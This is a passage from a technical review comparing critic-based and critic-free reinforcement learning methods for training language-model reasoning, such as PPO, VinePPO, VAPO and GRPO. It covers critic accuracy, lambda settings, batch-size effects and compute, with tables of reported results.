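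A standard check did not reveal this problem. Explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that a critic's predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well on this measure just by recognising which problems are hard. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 from the prompt, and keeps that prediction throughout the response, has an explained variance of 0.81. It is an excellent baseline, but its predictions don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

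### VinePPO's scores against PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with sampling. Their algorithm, VinePPO, generates nine continuations from the start of each reasoning step and uses their average reward in place of the critic's prediction. A step's advantage is the change in this average from before the step to after it, and every token in the step gets the same advantage. This is PPO's advantage calculation at $\lambda = 0$, applied to steps instead of tokens. Bootstrapping normally introduces bias, but VinePPO's predictions are unbiased, though noisy, because they average rewards from the policy's own continuations.

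By the same test, 70–90% of VinePPO's predictions fell within 0.05 of the true value. An average of nine samples cannot get that close at a position with an even chance of success, because the nearest possible values, 4/9 and 5/9, are both 0.056 away. The policy must therefore have almost always succeeded or almost always failed from most of the positions. PPO's critic made many of its mistakes on these positions, which should have been easy to judge.

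The team trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. All methods started from the same fine-tuned models and trained on 64 responses per question, in eight passes of eight responses each. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.1B | MATH, 1.1B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.3 | 15.5 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
| RLOO | 44.5 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 36.8 |
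| GRPO | 44.6 | 17.8 | 74.8 | 36.4 |
| PPO | 50.1 | 18.1 | 78.9 | 42.8 |
| VinePPO | 53.4 | 23.0 | 80.1 | 46.0 |

The accuracy measurements support DeepSeek's doubt that a critic can learn reliable forecasts for every token. A test with fewer continuations also counts against the critic. On MATH with the 1.1B model, VinePPO scored 21.2% with three continuations per step. With one continuation, which can predict only complete success or complete failure, it scored 19.9%, still slightly better than the trained critic's 18.1%.

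The same experiment also offers evidence for using a critic. VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only how values were estimated, so its lead of 1.2 to 4.9 points over PPO is evidence that more accurate credit for individual steps improves the policy. PPO also clearly beat RLOO and GRPO, which give every token in a response the same credit, in three of the four tests, even though its critic could barely rank possible next steps.

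PPO may have succeeded because a critic can reduce noise by recognising a hard problem, or a solution that has clearly gone wrong, even if it can't rank alternative steps. Tuning may also have helped PPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched extensively over its settings, including $\lambda$, the KL weight and the batch size. They started RLOO and GRPO from the settings that suited PPO and then tuned them further to stabilise training. This tuning was more careful than in many comparisons, but it still favoured PPO, and a broader search for RLOO and GRPO could have closed part of the 6-point gap on MATH with the 7B model.

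VinePPO used more samples than RLOO and GRPO when it beat them, because the count of 64 responses per question doesn't include the continuations it generates for prediction. A ten-step solution needs about 90 of these continuations. They slow each update, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in less time on the same hardware.

The table is also one of the few direct comparisons of RLOO and GRPO. Their scores are within 0.5 points of each other in all four tests, and each leads in two. This fits the algebra, by which the two methods can differ only modestly at eight responses per prompt.

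### How PPO collapses on long responses

The VinePPO study trained models on the worked solutions in GSM8K and MATH, but a faulty critic can do much more damage when a model writes thousands of tokens of exploratory reasoning. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance documented this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with two common PPO settings, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 and a critic initialised from a reward model. Responses became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME fell. The cause had to be in the advantages, because the reward came from a rule that checked only the final answer and did not favour short responses.

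The problem starts when the critic is initialized with a reward model's weights. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished text low scores. The critic therefore predicts a lower reward early in a response than near the end, whether or not the reasoning is good. PPO then credits the latest token for each small rise in the prediction.

The second part of the problem is the distance to the final reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight falls to $0.95^{1000} \approx 5 \times 10^{-23}$ over 1,000 tokens, which is far too small to correct the critic's overly optimistic predictions. For example, suppose a 1,000-token response ends in a wrong answer and earns −1, while the critic's prediction rises steadily from −0.5 at the first token to 0.5 at the last.

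| | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the first token | +0.02 | −0.5 |
| Advantage of the last token | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Critic's training target at the first token | −0.48 | −1 |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, only the last 85 tokens of this wrong response get a negative advantage, while the other 915 get a small positive one. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in their runs, where earlier tokens had more positively biased advantages. They attribute the shrinking responses to this bias, because it trains the policy to favor early tokens over later ones, which include most of the checking and revising that hard problems require.

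The last row of the table shows why the critic is slow to recover. PPO normally uses the same $\lambda$ to compute the critic's training targets, so at 0.95 the target for an early token is almost entirely the critic's own prediction. The target moves that prediction from −0.5 to −0.48, although the response earned −1. Information about real rewards reaches the last hundred or so tokens first and spreads to earlier tokens over many updates, while the policy is already learning from the faulty predictions.

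The same two settings worked for Huang and colleagues on TL;DR, where the summaries were short enough for some of the final reward to reach the first token. Settings that work for summaries can therefore ruin a reasoning run, and using them for PPO in a reasoning comparison with GRPO will make the critic look much worse than it would with suitable settings.

### Setting λ to 1

The simplest repair is to stop bootstrapping by setting $\lambda = 1$. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, where they used PPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They initialised the critic from the base model instead of a reward model, set its learning rate to five times the policy's, and updated it 12 times for each policy update. Reward and response length both grew steadily, with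 no sign of the collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw.

Hu and colleagues report that their 32B model, trained with PPO, outperformed the R1-Zero version of the same base model, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks while needing only a tenth as many training steps. This shows that PPO can train a strong reasoning model, but it isn't a controlled comparison with GRPO. Hu and colleagues assembled their own set of 129,000 problems and removed those that a model nearly always or never solved. They then trained the 32B model for 100 more steps on about 13,000 problems that it had found especially hard. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so nobody can tell how much of the lead came from the choice of problems.

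The run also gives little evidence that the critic helped. At $\lambda = 1$ a critic serves only as a baseline, and Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt, enough to compute an accurate baseline without a critic. By the noise calculation used for ReMax, using the average reward of the other 63 responses as the baseline adds less than 2% to the noise that would remain with the prompt's true mean reward. The critic could have done better only by adjusting its prediction within a response. The evidence is stronger that this critic did no visible harm.

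### Pretraining the critic and separating the two λ values

Yuan and colleagues tried to make bootstrapping work with VC-PPO, which changes PPO in two ways. First, before reinforcement learning begins, they freeze the policy, have it generate responses, and train the critic on the actual rewards until its predictions stabilize. This removes the false upward slope. Second, they always train the critic at $\lambda = 1$, so its targets are real outcomes, but let the policy use a lower $\lambda$ to reduce noise.

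They tested both changes with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens. All four VC-PPO rows in the table use a pretrained critic that trains at $\lambda = 1$.

| Method | Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | none | 35.8 |

The rows for 0.95 and 0.99 are some of the best evidence that a critic can learn something useful about long reasoning. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has practically no direct influence on tokens more than a few hundred positions from the end, so nearly everything the policy learned about the early part of its reasoning had to come through the critic's predictions. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives every token the real result, so it should have won easily if those predictions had been worthless, but it scored about 12 points lower.

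This seems to conflict with the chance-level ranking in the VinePPO study, but Yuan and colleagues used a much larger model, pretrained its critic, and did not test whether the critic could rank alternative next steps. They found that the critic's loss during pretraining fell quickly at first and then slowly, and they interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens are better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suggest that the longest pretraining run overfitted.

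When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the critic's predictions for later positions bias the policy gradient. Yuan and colleagues also offer a proof that training the critic with a different $\lambda$ from the policy's adds no bias, but it shows only that the critic's prediction for the current position cancels out, as any baseline does. VC-PPO works because pretraining makes the errors in later predictions smaller.

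The loss at $\lambda = 1$ is harder to reconcile with Open-Reasoner-Zero, where the same value worked well. Batch size could explain the difference. Hu and colleagues averaged each policy update over 8,192 responses, which removes much of the noise that a lower $\lambda$ is meant to reduce. The ByteDance team's later PPO runs split 8,192 responses into batches of 512 and made an update on each. If the VC-PPO runs did the same, each update had 16 times the variance of an Open-Reasoner-Zero update, so a critic that reduces variance would have helped more.

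With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 49.4% against 48.8%, and the two were level on Codeforces programming problems. A lead only on AIME is plausible because the training data was mostly mathematics, but it amounts to about three of the competition's 30 problems.

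The GRPO run may also have been poorly tuned. Yuan and colleagues say that it used the same experimental setting, but they do not report its number of responses per prompt or any search over its settings. For VC-PPO, they tried four values of $\lambda$, and at two of them, 0.9 and 1, it scored below GRPO. DeepSeek's own GRPO run on the same base model reached 47% on AIME, 8 points more than Yuan and colleagues' run at ByteDance. The training problems were different, so this doesn't prove that GRPO was poorly tuned, but the repaired critic may not account for all of VC-PPO's 10-point lead.

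### VAPO and its comparison with DAPO

A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method and compared it with a stronger critic-free competitor, DAPO. VAPO keeps VC-PPO's two repairs and sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of each response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which this formula sets to 5% of the response's length. GAE's effective horizon, in tokens, is therefore longer for a long response than for a short one. The table shows how much of the final reward reaches a token directly.

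| Response length | $\lambda$ under VAPO | Weight at the first token | Weight with a tenth of the response to come | The same with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.80 | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.14 | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ |

In a 10,000-token response, VAPO lets the final reward meaningfully affect roughly the last thousand or two tokens, where a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 would limit it to the last hundred. But the reward's weight at the first token is still close to zero at every length. For early reasoning, VAPO therefore relies on the critic, as VC-PPO does, and needs an accurate one.

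Ablations support this. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B using PPO with seven changes, then removed each change in turn. They scored each version by its average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem.

| Run | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without 16 responses per prompt (one instead) | 55 |
| Without extra training on correct responses | 54 |
| Without averaging the loss over tokens | 53 |
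| Without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of Qwen2.5-32B | 47 |

The largest losses came from removing each of the three changes that concern the critic and $\lambda$. Without critic pretraining, responses collapsed as they did under ordinary PPO. The seven losses add up to 123 points, but VAPO scores only 55 points above ordinary PPO, so the changes depend on one another and no single row measures what one change contributes on its own.

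VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO is better evidence for using a critic than VC-PPO's lead over GRPO. VAPO and DAPO started from the same base model, without fine-tuning on example solutions, and were scored on the same test. DAPO is also unlikely to have been poorly tuned, because several of VAPO's developers had also developed DAPO and had good reason to tune it well. Three repeats of VAPO all peaked at 60–61%, so its score was unlikely to be luck.

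Still, the comparison does not isolate the critic. Yue and colleagues call the experimental settings identical, but they also describe DAPO's score as a previously reported result, and they don't specify the training problems. VAPO also adds a loss term that trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, which DAPO or GRPO could use too because it doesn't require a critic. Without this term VAPO scored 54%, which reduces its lead over DAPO to 4 points, or about one AIME problem. The paper says VAPO matched DAPO in 60% of the training steps, but VAPO also generates additional responses to pretrain its critic, so comparing steps understates the compute it uses.

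The version without length-adaptive $\lambda$ scored 45%, 5 points behind DAPO, even though it had a pretrained critic, the separate $\lambda$ for critic targets and every other improvement. On long responses, a good critic-free method can therefore beat a mostly repaired PPO.

### Critic-based methods in 2026

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi and colleagues, 2026) turns these repairs into a more standard design, BPCO. It trains the critic on actual final rewards, adapts $\lambda$ to response length, and leaves the policy's advantages unnormalised. It also restricts the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, so a critic for pass-or-fail rewards cannot predict 3. In tests on models with 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters, BPCO consistently improved on a strong critic-based method and matched or exceeded group-based methods while sampling only one response per prompt.

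In BPCO, the critic can also see material the policy never sees, such as a reference answer or a grading rubric. *Le Critique* (2026) also studies this approach. It still satisfies the rule for baselines, because the reference answer is fixed before the policy writes anything. It could make the critic's task much easier, since noticing that a solution is heading away from a known answer takes less skill than solving the problem. Qi and colleagues found that the gains varied by task and that overfitting could cancel them when training data was scarce.

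Qi and colleagues conclude that critics are not an inherent weakness of reinforcement learning for language models, and the evidence from VC-PPO and VAPO supports this. It is less clear whether BPCO is better than GRPO. The methods trained on equal numbers of responses, but that measure leaves out the critic's computation and memory, which a smaller critic can reduce. Qi and colleagues also developed their critic through controlled tests, so a small advantage for BPCO would mean little unless GRPO's clipping limits, loss averaging and group size were tuned with similar care. BPCO samples only one response per prompt, so it sees many more prompts than GRPO for the same number of responses. VAPO's ablation suggests that this is not always an advantage, since VAPO scored 5 points lower with one response per prompt than with 16.

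Researchers have other reasons to bring the critic back for agent tasks. *Turn-PPO* (2025) has the critic make one prediction per turn of an interaction instead of one per token, which leaves far fewer steps between each prediction and the final reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 40 turns away still has a weight of about 13%, even if those turns contain tens of thousands of tokens. The paper presents the method as a way around GRPO's limitations on tasks with many turns, where a single advantage has to cover every decision the agent made.

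*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou et al., 2026) argues that GRPO causes delays because it can't compute an advantage until every attempt in the group has finished, and some attempts take far longer than others. Asynchronous training avoids the delay by updating the policy while other attempts are still running. The paper's method, SAO, makes one attempt per prompt and gets its advantages from a critic. Ordinary GRPO can't use a single attempt per prompt, because the group average would equal that attempt's reward and the advantage would always be zero. Any comparison with SAO must let GRPO sample groups, so the two methods differ in how they collect data as well as in how they compute advantages.

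SAO depends on a well-prepared critic, as VC-PPO and VAPO do. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes large-scale pretraining of the value model as the part of SAO that stabilises training. Its lightweight reproduction of SAO omits that stage and initialises the critic from the policy.

However, learning from single attempts does not require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also trains asynchronously on one attempt per prompt, but it uses rewards from other prompts as the baseline. Like REINFORCE++, it has the drawback that easy and hard prompts share a baseline. *FlashREINFORCE* describes its method as the first critic-free one of this kind to work in long training runs, with large models and with attempts from outdated policies. Tests of a critic-based method for single attempts should therefore include a method like this one as well as GRPO, which was designed for groups.

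## The 2026 study that matched batch sizes across 1,200 runs

Most comparisons of PPO with GRPO test one batch size per task, so they don't show how batch size affects the ranking. VAPO, for example, used batches of 512 responses, and SAO used batches of 128. Wei and colleagues at Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University varied the batch size $B$ from 4 to 65,536. PPO generally led when batches were small, and GRPO usually caught up or overtook it as they grew.

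The study includes more than 1,200 training runs, but only 96 of them trained language models. The rest trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, on two simulated control tasks.

### One objective and three levels of bootstrapping

Many comparisons change the clipping rule, the KL penalty or the loss averaging along with the critic. Wei and colleagues removed these differences by giving every method the same policy objective, which multiplies each token's advantage by its probability ratio and excludes tokens whose ratio falls outside 0.5 to 5. The language-model runs had no KL penalty.

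The methods still differed in how they computed advantages and how they divided a batch among prompts. GRPO sampled up to 16 responses per prompt, while PPO sampled one, so PPO batches covered more prompts at the same $B$.

The study ran PPO with VAPO's length-adaptive $\lambda$, in which a larger $\alpha$ means less bootstrapping. At the first token of a long response, the final reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. The study used $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which give weights of about 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51. VAPO used 0.05, so it bootstrapped more heavily than any of the study's PPO runs.

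| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Two-layer network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Batch sizes | 4–65,536 | 4–4,096 | 128–2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

In the control tasks, the policy balances a pole (Pendulum) or makes a robot run (HalfCheetah). In the mathematics tasks, it earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the terminal tasks, it types shell commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests score the final state of the system.

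Because the number of updates was fixed, a larger batch also meant more training data. A mathematics run used 3,200 responses at $B = 4$ and 3.3 million at $B = 4{,}096$. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of larger batches from that of more data, and GRPO might have caught up at $B = 4$ if it had trained for longer.

### Mathematics

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. The starting model scored 20.0.

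| $B$ | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The best PPO version beat GRPO by 2.7 points at $B = 4$ and by 1.9 points at $B = 16$, and each lead is more than three times its standard error. Picking the best of three versions after seeing the results biases the comparison toward PPO, but only slightly here, because the version with $\alpha = 0.5$ was best both times.

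Very small groups may explain part of GRPO's deficit. At $B = 4$, GRPO had two prompts with two responses each. If the policy solves a problem half the time, both responses get the same reward in half of the pairs, which makes those pairs unusable for GRPO, and a quarter of batches contain no usable pair. PPO can learn from all four responses, so its lead at this batch size need not mean that the critic identified good reasoning steps.

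At $B = 1{,}024$, GRPO beat PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ by 2.0 points and tied with the other two versions. Wei and colleagues call a result a tie unless one method leads by more than twice the standard error.

The ties at $B = 4{,}096$ may be due more to the benchmarks than to the algorithms. Between $B = 1{,}024$ and $B = 4{,}096$, GRPO's accuracy on held-out problems of the kind it trained on rose from 55.1% to 56.8%, while its benchmark average did not improve. PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ reached 57.5% on those held-out problems at $B = 4{,}096$. Its 0.7-point lead over GRPO is about 2.5 standard errors, which would count as a small win under the study's rule.

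### Terminal tasks

Wei and colleagues averaged each terminal agent's scores on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite. They also tested each agent on 500 held-out tasks from its training collection. The table gives both scores in per cent, with the benchmark average first.

| $B$ | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 / 52.7 | 33.8 / 56.1 | 32.0 / 58.1 |
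| 512 | 32.9 / 61.5 | 37.5 / 66.6 | 38.8 / 62.3 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 / 70.8 | 39.1 / 69.7 | 38.5 / 69.5 |

The largest gap is PPO's 5.9-point lead on the benchmarks at $B = 512$, with $\alpha = 1.5$. The same two agents were only 0.8 points apart on the held-out tasks, so 5.9 points probably overstates the difference. The leads with $\alpha = 0.5$ are more consistent, ranging from 3.4 to 5.1 points across both batch sizes and both kinds of test.

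Each score comes from a single training run, so the study's error margins reflect only repeated evaluations of the finished agent, not variation between training runs. PPO's leads at the two smaller batch sizes all depend on the same two GRPO runs, one at each size. PPO led in all of these comparisons, so it probably has a real advantage, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

At $B = 2{,}048$, the three benchmark averages are within 0.6 points of one another. Because of evaluation noise, only a gap of roughly 2 points or more would count as a lead, so a small difference could still exist.

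### What the critics could see

In these experiments, Wei and colleagues gave each language-model critic unusual help. They trained it before reinforcement learning began and provided it with information that the policy never received. This information was the reference answer and a worked solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks.

To measure the effect of this information, they also trained PPO in mathematics with a critic given only the information available to the policy. Near the end of a response, the critic with the answer explained 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for the other. Yet the trained policies differed by only 0.9 points at most on held-out problems and 0.3 on the benchmark average, so the extra information probably does not explain PPO's lead in mathematics. But this test covered only $\alpha = 1.5$, where PPO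 relies least on the critic's predictions, and it did not include $B = 4$.

Wei and colleagues did not repeat the test on terminal tasks, where the information could matter more. *Le Critique* trained Qwen3-4B with $\lambda = 1$ and gave the critic hidden information on several tasks. The largest gain came on multi-turn Sudoku, where the critic had the completed grid. On a task of predicting a program's inputs and outputs, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than a group average. PPO's lead in the terminal runs is therefore evidence for a critic with access to the grading tests, and an ordinary critic might not have achieved it.

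### The compute estimates

PPO has to train a second network, the critic, so a lead at equal batch size does not show which method needs less compute. Wei and colleagues estimated the H100 GPU-hours that an efficient implementation of each run would need by adding up the time for generating responses, training the policy and critic, and copying updated weights to the machines that generate text.

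On the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $B = 128$ scored 33.8% using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed $B = 512$ and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9%. At $B = 2{,}048$, where the scores were level, GRPO used 18–29% less compute than the two PPO versions. In mathematics, GRPO's best benchmark average came at $B = 1{,}024$, and none of the runs with larger batches beat it, though they used more compute.

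The estimates leave out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks and 0.5 for mathematics. Adding the 50 hours raises PPO's total from 91 to 141, so GRPO's 342 is 2.4 times as much rather than 3.8 times. All PPO runs on a task shared one pretrained critic, but someone training a single agent would need the full pretraining for that one run. At $B = 2{,}048$, where GRPO used fewer GPU-hours than PPO, including pretraining would widen the gap.

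Pretraining the critic also gave PPO extra data, and this extra was largest relative to the main run where PPO led. The mathematics critic was pretrained on 3,200 responses, as many as the whole run at $B = 4$ used. The terminal critic was pretrained on 16,000 attempts, compared with 25,600 in the run at $B = 128$. Even counting the pretraining attempts, PPO needed fewer than half as many attempts as GRPO at $B = 512$ to reach a similar score.

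Wei and colleagues kept the policy's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ for every language-model batch size, although Li and colleagues found that a model learns less from each response in larger batches unless the learning rate is raised too. With a higher rate, GRPO at $B = 512$ might have reached 32.9% with less compute. This makes the comparison between 91 and 342 GPU-hours less reliable than the one at $B = 2{,}048$, where both methods used the same batch size. Wei and colleagues also tuned PPO more, trying two critic learning rates and two numbers of passes over each batch.

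For the terminal tasks, the GPU-hours are estimates rather than measured running times. They assume that each GPU generates 1,583 tokens per second, the fastest rate in a replay of 192 attempts, and they exclude idle time and the processor time that the sandboxes use. That processor time grows with the number of attempts, so counting it would favour PPO's smaller batches.

### Alignment and noise scale

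To explain why the ranking changes, Wei and colleagues look at the direction of the gradient. Common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's overall size, so a good estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient $g$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and $g$ measures how well they align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

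Two numbers describe each method. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine between $g$ and the method's average gradient, $\mu$. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers it. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. A batch gradient $\hat g_B$ consists of $\mu$ plus random noise that averages to zero, so its squared length is on average

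$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_B \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu \rVert^2\left(1 + \frac{\nu}{B}\right).$$

The part that points along $g$ has an average length of $c\,\lVert\mu\rVert$. Dividing this by the typical length of the whole gradient gives the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B, g)\big] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$, but the cosine cannot exceed $c$. In an invented example, PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1.0 and a noise scale of 400.

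| $B$ | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

PPO's estimates are better in small batches because they contain less noise. GRPO's are better in large ones because averaging removes noise but not the error in PPO's direction. Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which they cross. Write $q$ for the squared ratio of GRPO's alignment to PPO's, which is $(1.0/0.8)^2 = 1.5625$ in this example. Then

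$$B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - q\,\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{q - 1} = \frac{400 - 156.25}{0.5625} \approx 433.$$

Lighter bootstrapping should raise both PPO's alignment and its noise scale. If alignment rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and the noise scale from 100 to 200, the crossover moves to a batch size of about 1,650. If the two methods have equal alignment and PPO has less noise, the curves approach each other but never cross, which would look like a tie at large batch sizes.

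Wei and colleagues tested this model in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ at $B = 65{,}536$ and predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

The assumed trade-off between alignment and noise held less consistently. In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, but a lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic improved neither measure, and under the model, GRPO would be ahead at every batch size.

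Wei and colleagues did not test the trade-off on language models, where AdamW, token averaging and responses from slightly outdated policies all weaken the link between the cosine and actual progress. Separate work gives some support for using total responses as the batch size. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues extended a noise-scale model to GRPO on language models and found that the relevant quantity is approximately the number of prompts times the number of responses per prompt, which is the $B$ that Wei and colleagues matched.

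### Longer tasks and the control results

In the control runs, the crossover moved with the length and difficulty of the task. "GRPO from" is the smallest batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead, and "tie from" is the smallest from which PPO no longer led.

| Task | Actions | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
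| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |

Longer episodes generally delayed GRPO, and so did the harder task. A bound on the noise helps explain why. When a single reward between 0 and 1 arrives at the end of an episode, every action receives credit or blame for it, and the gradient's variance can grow in proportion to the number of actions. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah.

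In the longest HalfCheetah episodes, PPO's lead did not depend on bootstrapping. At every batch size, PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which does not bootstrap, scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ (on a scale from 0 to 1), so the critic helped there only as a baseline.

But this critic was a particularly good baseline because it received the running total of the robot's reward, which the policy did not. An episode's final reward is the sum of the rewards from each step, so the critic could subtract whatever the robot had earned before the current action. Chance events earlier in the episode then did not affect the action's credit. GRPO credited each action with the whole total. A method without a critic could make the same subtraction in this task, so PPO's lead overstates the need for a learned network. The subtraction isn't possible when a mathematics answer is only marked right or wrong,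 because there is no running total.

### Two earlier control studies

*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) reached a more sweeping conclusion in favour of critics. It trained policies on five control tasks with ten seeds each, and PPO clearly beat GRPO and several simpler critic-free methods on four of them. The exception was CartPole, a short balancing task in which PPO often reached the maximum score and then collapsed, possibly because the study used default settings without much tuning.

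The experiment was a poor test of GRPO. Its groups consisted of eight episodes from different random starting states, so the group average could not measure how hard each starting state was. GRPO scored about the same as REINFORCE with no baseline, which suggests this average contributed little. Groups of eight also did better than larger ones, and de Oliveira and colleagues suspect that mixing unrelated episodes was the reason. Wei and colleagues avoided this by starting all episodes in a group from the same state.

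PPO also updated its policy more often. All methods had a budget of one million steps, but PPO trained after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel simulations, while the critic-free methods waited for complete episodes. A HalfCheetah episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so PPO could collect about 980 batches and GRPO only 125, each with eight episodes. The result is consistent with PPO's lead at small batch sizes in the later study, but it does not show that GRPO would lose at larger ones.

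Another 2025 study, *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues), did vary the number of parallel simulations. It replaced PPO's critic with the average return of other episodes at the same time step. On HalfCheetah with four simulations, PPO scored 1,346 and the group method 1,032. With 128, PPO scored 1,517 and the group method 2,774. The group method also counted only rewards from the current step onwards, which GRPO did not do in the later study. This may be one reason it overtook PPO with far smaller batches.

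### RLOO and ReMax

Wei and colleagues trained neither RLOO nor ReMax, but their control results apply directly to RLOO. The GRPO in the control table is Dr. GRPO, whose gradient is RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. Each control update rescaled the gradient to a fixed length $\eta$, which cancels the factor:

$$\eta\,\frac{\frac{G-1}{G}\,\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}}{\big\lVert \frac{G-1}{G}\,\hat g_{\text{RLOO}} \big\rVert} = \eta\,\frac{\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}}{\lVert \hat g_{\text{RLOO}} \rVert}.$$

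No other difference between the two algorithms affected these runs. All episodes in a setting had the same length, there was no KL penalty, and each batch was used for only one policy update, so every probability ratio equalled 1. With the same random seed, RLOO would have made the same updates, apart from rounding.

The language-model results are less direct evidence about RLOO, because those runs used GRPO with division by the standard deviation. On the math tasks, rewards were 0 or 1 and groups had at most 16 responses, so the division could change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about 2. RLOO would probably have scored similarly there. This limit does not apply when terminal tasks give partial scores.

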